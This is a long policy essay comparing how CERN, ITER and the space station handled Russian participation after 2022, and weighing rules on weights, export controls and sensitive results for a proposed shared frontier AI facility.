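Hryn'ova's figures are good evidence that JINR is mostly a Russian institute in practice, but weaker evidence of a security risk at CERN. A sanctioned institute does not necessarily gain anything useful from working on a particle detector, and CERN publishes its results anyway. CERN's ban on military work does not cover its partners, so their weapons research would not breach the Convention. The case against JINR is therefore mainly about whether CERN should lend its reputation to institutions close to a government at war. Glazov's worry is also plausible,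 but it applies equally to the students at other Russian institutes whom CERN had already cut off.

### ITER keeps its Russian member

Russia is responsible for about 9.1% of ITER's construction. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* lets a member leave but does not let the others expel it. Under Article 24, the members can end the whole agreement only if every party consents, including Russia. General treaty law would let the other members act together against one that seriously breached the agreement, but the invasion of Ukraine was not obviously a breach of a treaty about fusion, and Russia has continued to deliver parts.

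Those parts include:

- one of the six ring-shaped magnets that encircle the chamber
- superconducting cable for other magnets
- gyrotrons, which heat the gas with microwaves
- panels for the inner wall
- electrical equipment that supplies and protects the magnets.

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, gained a new plant in the city of Glazov to make the superconductors, and the plant can produce 30 tonnes a year, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*.

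The EU cut most of its other research ties with the Russian state. In March 2022 the Commission announced that it would suspend cooperation with Russian bodies in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Zaharieva (2026), the EU's research commissioner, told the European Parliament that EU law forbids support for Russian bodies that are more than half publicly owned. But ITER was technically exempt from the sanctions (Research Professional News, *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*).

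The exemption did not prevent every delay. Russia had planned to ship its nine-metre-wide, 200-tonne ring magnet in May 2022. SpaceWar reported that a ban on Russian ships in European ports held it up. The magnet left St Petersburg for Marseille on 1 November (Euronews' *Despite tensions, Russia is shipping a giant magnet to France* (2022)).

The EU's auditors suggested that Russia's role would bring further delays and higher costs, but ITER disagreed, according to Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project*. In September 2023, Russian parts were still arriving, after "some delays" in 2022. ITER had many other causes of delay, so the effect of the war is hard to isolate.

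### The argument over ITER in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, Alice Teodorescu Måwe, a Swedish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission about Russia's role in ITER. She called it "deeply problematic" but accepted that in practice nobody could exclude one party without endangering the whole project (Teodorescu Måwe, *Russia's involvement in ITER*, 2025). In July, Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, confirmed that the other members could not exclude Russia (KSE Institute, *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor*, 2025). He said that only Moscow could decide to leave, but that its influence was "minimised".

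That reassurance seems too strong, because Russia can still block any decision that must be unanimous and has a say over who else may take part. When Britain considered becoming an ITER associate in 2023, it would have needed every member's agreement, including Russia's, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation* (2023).

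In 2026 ITER cooperated with Russia more than the country's membership required. On 4 June its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, signed a cooperation agreement in St Petersburg with the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear research centre. The two will exchange scientific information and together run research programmes, train young engineers and supervise doctoral students (ITER (2026)). In July a delegation from the institute visited the ITER site in France. Russia's science minister came the next day with Rosatom's research director and the head of JINR, and called ITER "a unique space of trust" (ITER (2026)).

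Russia's place in ITER became a wider public issue that September. On 7 September Jørgensen visited ITER, called fusion "a key strategic technology for Europe" and said the EU wanted to be first to commercialise it (ITER, *A key strategic technology for Europe*). Two days later Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) described the EU's dilemma over relying on Russian expertise for a technology it now considered strategic. The next day a Swedish report, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026), noted that critics were mainly worried about Europe's dependence on Russia and did not want to exclude Russian scientists from research in general.

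The Ukrainian energy analyst Olena Lapenko had made a harsher case in January, arguing in *The unpeaceful atom* (Lapenko, 2026) that ITER gives Russia access to dual-use work on superconductors, magnets and extreme cooling. Some of the Russian institutes involved also do defence work, and in her view ITER's legal immunities make sanctions harder to enforce. She acknowledged that CERN and ITER have different rules, but thought CERN had proved that the main obstacle was a lack of political will.

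Some evidence supports her concern. Rosatom's subsidiaries research and assemble nuclear weapons, according to *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, by the London defence institute RUSI. The head of Russia's ITER agency has also said of ITER that Russia is "advancing our own national program based on it". But he was talking about fusion research, which every member is entitled to pursue with what it learns from ITER. Lapenko does not identify any ITER technique that has appeared in a Russian weapon, though without inspections other members might not find out if one had.

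In its review of the 2024 accounts, the European Parliament called for strict application of EU sanctions within the existing arrangement, including restrictions on buying components for Europe's own deliveries to ITER (European Parliament's *Discharge 2024*).

### Why the station's partners stayed together

The Russian and American parts of the space station cannot easily operate without each other. The thin upper atmosphere slowly drags the station down, and Russian thrusters do most of the work of raising it again. American gyroscopes, which are heavy spinning wheels, normally keep the station pointing the right way, but Russian thrusters take over when the gyroscopes reach their limit. The American side has much larger solar panels and sends some of its electricity to the Russian modules.

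If the two sides separated, the Americans would need another way to keep the station in orbit. The Russians would have less power and would have to burn more fuel to control their modules. Neither could quickly build a replacement, and there are always people on board.

Russia tried to use this dependence as a threat. When the United States imposed sanctions in February 2022, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked publicly who would save the station from falling on America or Europe if cooperation ended. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told Putin that Russia would leave after 2024. But Russia never gave formal notice. In April 2023 NASA announced that Russia had committed to staying until 2028.

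Russia's threat was not very credible, because its cosmonauts had no other Russian station to go to. The Americans also became less dependent on Russian thrusters. One of their cargo ships raised the station's orbit in June 2022, and SpaceX craft have done so since 2024.

The two agencies meanwhile made their crews more dependent on each other. In July 2022, less than two weeks before Borisov's announcement, they agreed to fly Americans on the Russian Soyuz and Russians on American spacecraft. If one country has to ground its spacecraft, the other can still bring up crew trained to look after each side of the station.

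In July 2026 Roscosmos's current head, Dmitry Bakanov, announced that joint operations would continue through 2030, two years longer than he had said the previous summer. A Russian deputy prime minister's office said the two countries had a joint programme to wind down flights in late 2030 (The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026)). The announcement came despite recent tension over air leaks on the station. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the talks had also covered common technical standards for the two countries' future stations.

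In August NASA's station manager expected to extend the seat exchange by only a year or a year and a half (Ревтов, 2026, *NASA и «Роскосмос» могут продлить соглашение о перекрестных полетах на МКС*). By November the agencies had extended it to 2030. NASA's reason was that mixed crews ensure people trained for essential maintenance and spacewalks are always on board (Галкин, 2026, *Соглашение с Роскосмосом о перекрестных полетах на МКС продлено до 2030 года*).

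### Could CERN have expelled a full member?

CERN's Convention has an expulsion clause, though CERN did not need it for Russia. Under Article XIII, two-thirds of all members (17 of 25) can vote to expel a member that fails to fulfil its obligations under the Convention. The ITER and space station agreements have no equivalent.

Even if Russia had been a member, the clause might not have been enough to remove it. The Convention's obligations mostly concern paying contributions, exchanging information and respecting the independence of CERN's staff, and none concerns how a state treats its neighbours. A member that invaded another country but paid its contributions could argue that the Council had no grounds to remove it, and the dispute could go to the International Court of Justice. Even a member that did not pay would first lose its vote, once it owed more than two years' contributions.

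The closest precedent, Yugoslavia's suspension in 1992, also involved an observer, and it followed a United Nations embargo. In 2022 CERN could cite a General Assembly resolution condemning the invasion, but Russia could veto any embargo in the Security Council. A treaty that allowed expulsion only after UN sanctions could therefore not be used to expel a permanent member of the Council.

### Law, dependence, cost and politics

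| | CERN | ITER | Space station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's status in February 2022 | Observer with a five-year agreement | Full member | Partner that owns most of the modules on the Russian side |
| How the others could end its participation | Refuse to renew the agreement | No expulsion clause | No expulsion clause |
| What they would have had to replace | 2.3 million francs a year, equipment worth 50 million and some expertise | Magnets, heating systems, wall panels and electrical equipment | Most of the station's propulsion and a share of its crew transport |
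| Outcome by December 2026 | Ended in November 2024, except for JINR | Still a full member | Joint operations planned until 2030 |

Legal form explains much of the difference. CERN's agreement with Russia had an expiry date, so CERN could prepare for its end, while ITER's other members had no clause they could use to expel Russia. But CERN also had a five-year agreement with JINR and chose to keep it, so an easy exit did not by itself determine the outcome. The lack of an expulsion clause also doesn't explain why ITER signed an additional agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, which Lapenko rightly describes as a choice.

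Technical dependence best explains why cooperation on the space station continued. After the war began, ESA kept working with Roscosmos on the station but ended their joint work on ExoMars, which was months away from sending a European rover to Mars with a Russian launcher and landing platform. ESA now plans to launch the rover in 2028, about six years late. The rover could wait in storage while engineers found new parts, but the station has a crew on board and needs thrusters all the time.

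ITER falls between these two cases. Its members could wait for replacement parts, as ESA did, but the project was already years behind schedule. ITER's dependence on Russia should decline as Russia finishes its deliveries, although operators may still need Russian help to repair the parts Russia built.

The cost of replacement supports the same conclusion. Harici puts ITER's cost at about €19 billion, so Russia's 9.1% share would be worth roughly €1.7 billion, more than 30 times the cost of the equipment CERN had to replace. That figure is only a rough guide, because Russia has already delivered many of its parts and other countries might pay more to make the rest. ExoMars also suggests that cost alone is not decisive, since ESA accepted a long delay and a large bill.

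Agreement was politically much easier at CERN, where almost all the members are European. ITER's members include China and India, which abstained when the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion. Even if ITER had allowed expulsion by two-thirds of its weighted votes, expelling Russia without China's and India's support would have required Euratom, Japan, South Korea and the United States all to agree. Under the voting rules drafted in 2006, those four would together have had exactly six of the nine votes.

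The EU has also treated nuclear energy more leniently than most other Russian industries. As of September 2026, it had never sanctioned the sector (Mukhina, 2026, *EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector*), and its members still imported €347.9 million worth of Russian nuclear fuel in 2025. ITER's exemption from sanctions therefore fits a wider European policy, and the EU might have hesitated to expel Russia even if the treaty had allowed it.

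Fear that dual-use knowledge would reach Russia explains very little of the difference. Russian scientists can still read CERN's papers and download its open data. ITER and the space station share technology that national export laws control, yet Russia still takes part in both. If the other governments had acted mainly to keep sensitive knowledge from Russia, they would have had less reason to cut ties at CERN than at ITER or the space station.

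## What would a shared frontier AI facility produce, and who has proposed one?

The most valuable product of a shared AI facility would be a trained model, which is stored as a file. A member that copied the file before leaving could run the model without the other members. The facility's equipment, mainly data centres full of specialised chips, would stay in place. Equipment also limited what members could take from earlier collaborations: Spain took no accelerator with it when it left CERN, and Russia could not easily take its part of the space station home.

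### What members could take with them

The facility would produce a file containing the model's weights, which are made up of individual numbers called parameters. According to FCT, Portugal's science funding agency, a recent EU competition asked for a model with at least 400 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a 400-billion-parameter model takes up 800 gigabytes. It would fit on a portable drive and take just under two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold and run it. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, so anyone who obtains the weights avoids most of the cost.

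Members with only hosted access could not copy the file, but they could collect the model's answers to a great many questions and train a second model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The second model is usually weaker than the original, and the facility could look for suspicious patterns of queries and block them.

The facility would also develop training methods, such as ways to select data or get more out of each chip. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that leading laboratories rely on trade secrets more than patents because they don't want to reveal these techniques. A method may fit in a few pages or in one engineer's memory. Former OpenAI adviser Miles Brundage observes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that companies fairly often surprise one another with new capabilities, which suggests that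 each knows things the others do not. A facility that combined their secrets would have more to lose than any one company.

Evaluation results can be sensitive too. Staff would test whether a model could help someone attack computer systems or make a biological weapon. A short summary of these tests reveals little, but the full record may include the exact questions that led the model to give dangerous answers.

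Some of the models' discoveries might themselves be dangerous. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 plan by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), gives the example of advances in cybersecurity that attackers could also use. As with the bird flu papers, someone with the results could use them without the model that produced them.

Finally, staff would take what they learned to their next jobs. Supporters of a shared facility usually count this as a benefit. CFG wants scientists to bring techniques back to their home institutions. Hoos and Irgens, board members of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, list the return of trained people among six reasons for CERN's success. At a facility with secrets, however, staff who leave can take those secrets with them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) recalls Klaus Fuchs,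 a German refugee with British citizenship who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the American atomic bomb.

### Why a collider or a reactor is different

A state that leaves CERN keeps the published papers but loses its place at the accelerator. A member that left ITER with every drawing it had received would still need factories, tritium and billions of euros to build a reactor. A member that left a shared AI facility with a model's weights would need only a few servers to run the model.

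A member that withdrew would still lose the computing power and colleagues it needed to train the next model, and newer models quickly overtake older ones. The remaining members could withhold anything new, as Indonesia did in the dispute over flu samples.

Copying is also hard to detect. Belfield compares sending weights to licensed organisations in each member state with sending enriched uranium to power stations, and suggests that an international agency could oversee the process. Nuclear inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would have to monitor computers and networks instead.

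### What export law covers

The American control-list entry for weights, 4E091, covered only unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. That is about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Companies based in 18 allied countries and territories could receive controlled weights without an individual licence, but 14 of CERN's 25 members, including Switzerland, were not among the 18. A facility with CERN's membership would therefore have needed American licences to share such a model among its members.

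On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the wider rule and not enforce it. General export rules still apply, and most unpublished weights probably count as unlisted technology under them. An American company would need a licence mainly to send weights to embargoed states, certain blacklisted organisations or anyone it knows will use them for weapons of mass destruction. The department could add weights to its control list without waiting for Congress.

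For now, US law restricts chips more than model weights. The operators of a facility outside the United States would almost certainly want American chips, and the November 2026 rule on remote computing could apply if the facility's users included Chinese companies.

China is moving towards controls on the models themselves. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but does not cover giving foreigners access to one through a website, app or programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect,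 exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Under the draft, a Chinese laboratory could fairly easily give the other members hosted access, but it would need permission to install a restricted model in a shared data centre abroad. Both countries' rules also make it easier to release a model to everyone than to share it with a few partners. The bird flu researchers had the same problem when they agreed to limit who could read their papers.

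### Four designs for a shared facility

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. Four detailed ones compare as follows:

| | CFG | Abecassis and colleagues | Belfield | Brundage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada; others with fewer rights | Middle powers, chosen by the founders | United States, its allies and leading companies | Eventually all countries, led at first by the United States |
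| Secrecy | Two security tiers | Findings shared among members, within security limits | Protection against spying by states | Security first; training secrets split among teams |
| Weights | Open, licensed or hosted, depending on risk | Founders decide; probably licensed | Hosted, or copies for licensed organisations | Hosted at first; weaker models distributed |
| Export control | Excludes companies tied to untrusted governments | Depends on buying American chips | Builds on American chip controls | Wants chips that are harder to smuggle, so more countries can buy them |
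| Leaving | Suspension and expulsion, but no rules on what a leaver keeps | Silent | Members may withdraw; no terms | Silent |

Abecassis and colleagues, a group of 29 researchers that includes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, propose a partnership for "bridge powers", countries that have AI talent and computing of their own but too little to keep up alone. They estimate that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. The partnership would combine its members' computers, researchers and data, and bet on new methods. It would not try to match American spending, at least at first. Members would depend less on American models but would still need American chips.

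Belfield wants the United States to lead the facility. Frontier AI has much greater military uses than the work of CERN, ITER or the space station, so Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Belfield's preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies received different levels of technology and access depending partly on what they paid. American security agencies would protect the computers, which would be in the United States, and Washington would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners. Belfield also mentions a discouraging precedent, the wartime Manhattan Project, in which Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists and the United States then denied them access to the bomb.

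Brundage's plan is for civilian AI and would eventually include China, though Brundage admits that China and the United States barely trust each other. Companies and countries could join gradually. One might commit 1% of its computing power, another might match it, and so on. Brundage has not decided how to handle military uses, but considers allowing some defensive projects.

CFG pays the most attention to legal form. It recommends a joint undertaking, a body that the EU can create to do research with companies and national governments. EuroHPC, the EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation would take years. But non-EU countries would probably have to take part through association with EU programmes, and Britain's place in ITER lapsed while it waited for such an association.

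The plans also show how hard it is to combine secrecy with openness. CFG would let scientists across Europe work on less sensitive programmes and keep the more sensitive ones in a central facility. Brundage would divide up the training secrets so that a leaker or defector knew only some of them, but worries that outsiders might then find the project harder to trust. Belfield warns that protection against hostile states could mean intrusive vetting, restrictions on foreign travel and work in windowless rooms. Such conditions would make it harder to recruit the researchers whom Abecassis and colleagues hope to attract by offering more transparency than companies do.

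CFG's rules on weights could also disappoint members. The facility would publish its early models, license riskier ones to qualified companies that help pay for the research, and offer only hosted access to the most dangerous. As the models became more valuable, members would therefore receive less that they could keep.

None of the four plans specifies whose export licence the facility would need before sending model weights from one member to another, and they cover members' departure in even less detail. CFG would let members suspend a state's votes, restrict its access or, for serious breaches such as unauthorised technology transfer, expel it, but does not specify what that state would have to delete. It also cites CERN's seven-year minimum commitment as a model for stable funding, although that minimum applied only in CERN's first years.

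Belfield expects the threat of withdrawal to restrain Washington, but does not say what a departing ally could keep. Brundage asks how members could close down a failed project, but does not answer the question. Abecassis and colleagues would spread some of the computing across several countries, so a departing member might still have part of the facility on its own territory.

### What Europe has funded

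In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in Paris that she had launched the idea of a CERN for AI. The Commission then described two programmes as close to it: AI gigafactories, which are large computing centres in several countries, and AI for Science, which is mainly a set of research grants. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words". They argue that CERN succeeded because a treaty gave it independence and stable public money, and because it brought people and equipment together in one place. Hoos has long campaigned for such a laboratory and is one of Abecassis's co-authors, but the criticism seems fair, because computing centres and research grants, though useful, do not amount to a joint laboratory.

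The Commission also opened a competition in February 2026 for one project to train a frontier model, with a prize that included up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). In June it chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EUROPA will build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages. Since anyone will be able to download the model, the partners do not need rules on who may keep a copy.

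A plan for a joint laboratory has moved more slowly. France, Germany and the Commission announced a European frontier AI initiative in November 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that the initiative had attracted 30 leading researchers by January and was due to launch in late March. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed it as the world's best-funded non-profit AI project, but urged the organisers to settle how they would share resources and protect the work.

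On 2 December 2026 seven European countries launched EFAI, the European Future AI Lab, which probably grew out of that initiative. The French presidency presented it as a public-private effort to advance "sovereign" European research (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). Governments will contribute computing time, and private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

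EFAI is much closer to a shared laboratory than the gigafactories, but it relies on private money and so doesn't meet one of Hoos and Irgens's requirements, that funding be entirely public. It is also small. CFG thought a serious attempt would need €30 to €35 billion in its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a single leading training run would cost about $2.8 billion in 2027. Unless governments give EFAI a great deal of computing time, it will have to rely more on new ideas than on scale.

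European governments also disagree about how much they need a joint frontier laboratory. In May 2026 Germany set aside €125 million for a contest to create new AI laboratories in Europe (TechCentral.ie, *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort*, 2026). In September von der Leyen told the European Parliament that Europe did not have to develop frontier technology itself to gain the most from it (Soares and Jahangir, *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, 2026).

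### The case against building one

Some people who worry about dangerous AI think a shared facility would be a distraction. They believe the world lacks enforcement more than research, so they want governments to agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then set up an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They think governments would probably fund a new laboratory that tries to catch up with the leading companies, which would do little to restrain them. Merging those companies and pausing development might make AI safer, but they consider that unrealistic.

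Chatham House raises a milder version of the same concern. It warns that technical research could draw attention away from regulation, and that moving safety researchers to a separate institution could leave them knowing less about what companies are doing.

Belfield's answer is to have both a joint project and an inspection agency. Members of a joint project would have to tell one another when a large training run was due and how much computing power it would use. They could share some of this information, along with edited evaluation results, to reassure rival states. This is a good reason to think the two ideas are compatible, but governments would still have limited time to negotiate both. That objection seems weaker against EFAI, whose sponsors mainly want to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers and might not have spent the money on inspections anyway.

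Critics also fear that a shared facility would speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Brundage largely accepts that it could, because combining computing power, engineers and trade secrets would probably make models improve faster. But Brundage argues that the project would work on security and safety first, and that a large lead would let it slow down when necessary. It would have such a lead only if most of the leading companies joined, and would otherwise be one more competitor.

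Belfield argues that rivals would fear an allied project less than a purely American one, because a planned surprise attack is hard to keep secret when several governments and companies are involved. But Belfield also suggests that chipmakers could eventually sell their best chips only to the project. China would probably see that as an attempt to hold it back, however many countries took part.

EFAI is probably too small to change the pace of the AI race much. The concern applies more to a facility as large as the one Brundage wants, because a leak of its pooled training methods could help every competitor.

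## Which rules on sensitive results would work for a shared AI facility?

The plans for a "CERN for AI" take little from the rules that CERN, ITER, the space station and the genome projects applied to sensitive results. Governments wrote most of those rules for equipment and drawings that were of limited use without a factory. A new treaty should copy a rule only if it would still work for output that can be copied without effort, needs no special facility to misuse, and leaves no trail once shared.

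Model weights fit that description closely, because companies rent out the chips needed to run them. The facility's other products fit it less well. Training methods are even easier to copy than weights, but using them takes a large data centre. Only parts of the test records are dangerous. So a rule that fails for weights can still work for other things the facility makes.

### Choosing a harmless subject

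CERN could promise openness because its founders chose a field with few military uses, and because a particle accelerator cannot quickly be switched to another field. Members of a shared AI facility could agree to use a frontier model only for medicine or climate research, but the same model could still write software for attacking a power grid. Limiting research to fields with few military uses therefore fails as a rule for general-purpose models, though it could suit a facility that built only narrow ones, such as weather-forecasting models.

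The nearest substitute is to choose what the model learns from. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026, by removing material on cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filter removed about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained.

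A likely reason is that much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. Moonshot then published the weights on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), so others can try to train the missing material back in, as researchers did with the biological model Evo 2. Filtering is still worth doing because it happens before there is a model to copy, but it would not make a frontier model safe to hand out.

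### Publishing by default

Open publication worked at CERN because readers could do little harm with a physics paper, and it worked for the Human Genome Project because a reference sequence was useful to almost everyone and posed little danger. But publishing a model's weights gives every reader the finished model, and the facility cannot take it back.

A promise to publish all weights would also be hard to keep. Abecassis and colleagues expect national security agencies to oppose such releases as models improve, and they report that the most advanced closed models have already crossed the risk thresholds that trigger strong protection of the weights. A facility bound by a rule like CERN's might have to break it just as its models became valuable.

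The treaty could instead set a default for each kind of output. The facility would publish its safety research, summaries of its tests, and models well behind the frontier. It would withhold the weights of its strongest models and the methods for training them. Each withheld item would need a date for members to reconsider it, since permanent exceptions could gradually cover everything. CERN delays the release of research data so that its physicists can publish first. A delay at the AI facility could also give people time to fix systems that a new model can attack.

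### Promises about use

ITER's members could accept a peaceful-use pledge without inspections partly because a nuclear weapon also needs uranium or plutonium, which international inspectors already monitor. A member could use a copied AI model to plan a cyberattack without needing any monitored material.

Private licences have the same weakness. Abecassis and colleagues mention that Meta's licence for its downloadable Llama models prohibits most military applications. Meta can object if it learns of a breach, but it can't see how people use the models on their own computers. At a shared facility, a pledge would still give members legal grounds to act against a breach if one were discovered. To make discovery likely, the facility would have to run the model itself and record how members use it.

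The pledge would also need a definition of "peaceful". An army that asks the model to find flaws in its own network is defending itself, but the same flaws may exist in other countries' networks. The space station partners avoided this problem by letting the provider of each module decide which uses of it are peaceful. That was acceptable because each partner mainly wanted to avoid hosting work it disliked.

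Members of an AI facility would all use one model that they paid for together. A common list of forbidden uses, with a members' vote on disputed cases, would be better than letting the host judge every use or letting each member judge its own. A host that judged every use could approve its own military projects and refuse everyone else's. If each member judged its own uses, the most permissive government would in effect set the standard.

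### National law, markings and interfaces

Both ITER and the space station let national export law override the duty to share. This rule does pass the test on copying, because a government can refuse a licence before anything leaves the country. But it would be politically weaker at an AI facility than at ITER, because the weights might be kept in one country, whose government could then withhold the whole product from the other members. ITER's parts come from seven members, so a refusal would usually affect one component or drawing, and the refusing government would be delaying a machine it had helped to pay for.

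Members should therefore ask the host for a standing licence, like the EU's licences for large projects, before they pay for anything. The host would probably insist on a right to suspend the licence in an emergency, so the treaty should define the grounds for suspension and require the host to explain any suspension to the other members within days.

Markings worked on the space station because a recipient needed a marked drawing for one job, and governments could write the same restriction into their contractors' contracts. But a thief can delete the label from a file of model weights, and a second model trained to imitate the first would not carry it. Markings are still useful for documents, such as detailed test records, that the facility sends to people who want to obey the rules.

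The station's practice of sharing only interfaces suits AI better than any other approach in these treaties. Members could likewise use a hosted model without learning what is inside it, though the facility would have to limit and monitor queries so that nobody could train a good imitation on the model's answers.

However, the model's answers alone give members little basis for trusting it. A health ministry that wants to use the model in hospitals may need to know how the facility trained it and where it fails. Station partners can obtain detailed design data when safety requires it, and an AI facility could similarly let members' specialists examine the weights on its premises, using computers that prevent copying.

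### Committees and reviewers

NIH's data access committees handle a manageable number of applications and rely on users to report their own breaches. That is acceptable when a breach threatens someone's privacy, but it is too weak for model weights that could help thousands of people attack computer systems.

The All of Us programme, which keeps individual records on its own platform, is a better precedent for an AI facility. The facility's committee could not read every query, so it would approve users and their purposes, and leave the queries to automatic filters and spot checks. Some harmful queries would get through, but the facility could close the accounts they came from.

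Review before publication failed in the bird flu case mainly because it came late and officials had no practical way to share the details selectively. A facility would need to review a model before a large training run, before members use it, and before any release. From the first day, it would also need a legal way to share results with selected foreigners.

CFG proposes two independent expert boards, one for Mission Alignment and one for Scaling & Deployment, which could do some of this reviewing. But they would mainly give guidance, and the member countries would keep control. The American biosecurity board was also only advisory. Governments that have spent billions on a model will be impatient to use it, so the reviewers should at least have the power to delay a release for a fixed period.

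### Why equal licences could mean equal copies

Suppose the founders of an AI facility copied ITER's rule of equal treatment and its free, permanent licences for public research, replacing "fusion" with "AI".

The facility's staff would train the model, so the facility would own it as generated intellectual property. ITER's rules cover recorded, confidential know-how as well as copyright and other rights, so they seem to cover a file of weights even if lawyers disagree about whether any of those rights protects it. Each member would then have a permanent right to use the model for public research and to let its universities do the same.

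A member could also reasonably argue that a licence to use a model is worthless without a copy of the model. At ITER, a licence comes with information about the invention, and the member still has to build the hardware. With a model, the information a member needs is the weights. If the host's researchers already had a copy, the rule on equal treatment would strengthen the other members' claim to one. Read literally, the terms could oblige a facility with 20 members to hand out 20 copies. Each member could then pass its copy to several laboratories, and carelessness at any one of them could expose the model.

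The host could use its export law to refuse a member a copy of the model, but the members would then not be equal in practice, even if the agreement said they were. It would be clearer to give each member an equal right to query the model, an agreed share of computing time and a vote on releases, but no right to a copy unless the members approved one.

ITER's distinction between background and generated property also needs to change for a shared AI facility. An ITER contractor can keep a secret heat treatment separate from a new method of joining metals. But if a member contributes confidential hospital records for training, the records influence weights throughout the model, which may sometimes reproduce parts of them. Removing the data would require retraining the model.

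ITER's licences would still suit many inventions that members make with the model's help. A new battery material, for instance, has to be made in a factory, and the material's owner could license it to the other members on equal terms without giving anyone the model.

| Rule | What made it work | Does an AI facility meet the condition? | Verdict | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless subject | A field with little military value | No, the models are general-purpose | Fails | Filter training data; build narrow models where they are enough |
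| Publishing by default | Readers could do little harm with the results | Only for some outputs | Fails for strong weights | Separate defaults, with dates for reconsidering |
| Peaceful-use pledge | Weapons also needed materials under inspection | No | Too weak alone | Define "peaceful"; keep records of use |
| National export law as override | Many suppliers, each controlling a part | No, if one host holds the weights | Secure, but gives the host a veto | Standing licence with narrow grounds for suspension |
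| Marking items | Recipients with one job and binding contracts | For documents, not weights | Fails for weights | Keep for test records and similar papers |
| Sharing only interfaces | Partners could use a module without its design | Yes, through hosted access | Works | Limit queries; allow inspection on site |
| Provider judges peaceful use | Separate modules with separate owners | No, everyone shares the model | Fails | Common list of forbidden uses |
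| Access committee | Few applicants and limited harm from a breach | Partly | Works with hosted access | Approve users; filter queries automatically |
| Review before publication | Reviewers who see a result before it spreads | Yes, if it starts early | Works | Power to delay; legal route for limited sharing |
| Equal licences | A licence did not supply the finished product | No | Fails if it includes copies | Equal use and votes, no automatic copy |

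### The lattice results under each set of rules

A recent discovery shows how these rules would handle a real result. On 30 November 2026, the American AI company Anthropic published AI-generated findings on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about such grids are hard enough for cryptographers to use them to protect secrets. A large quantum computer would break most of today's public-key encryption, and the main replacements depend on lattices.

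Anthropic had sent the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November. Their verdict appeared on the day of publication in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). The most striking result was a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose algebraic pattern makes encryption more efficient but may also help an attacker. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards designed to resist quantum computers, use structured lattices.

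If each structured part of the lattice has size n, and the number of parts stays fixed, the attack takes roughly

n^(c·log n)

steps, where c is a constant. This grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected as n increases. Both standards fix n at 256 and gain strength by adding parts instead, so the discovery says little about them directly. The constant also matters a great deal. With c equal to 1 and logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 2^64 steps, which may sound feasible. CIRG's own estimate for the weakest versions of the standards was far above 2^1000 quantum operations, many more than earlier attacks require, and those were already hopeless in practice.

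Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. CIRG advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, but expected someone to improve the attack soon. On 3 December, the US standards agency NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged a faster transition.

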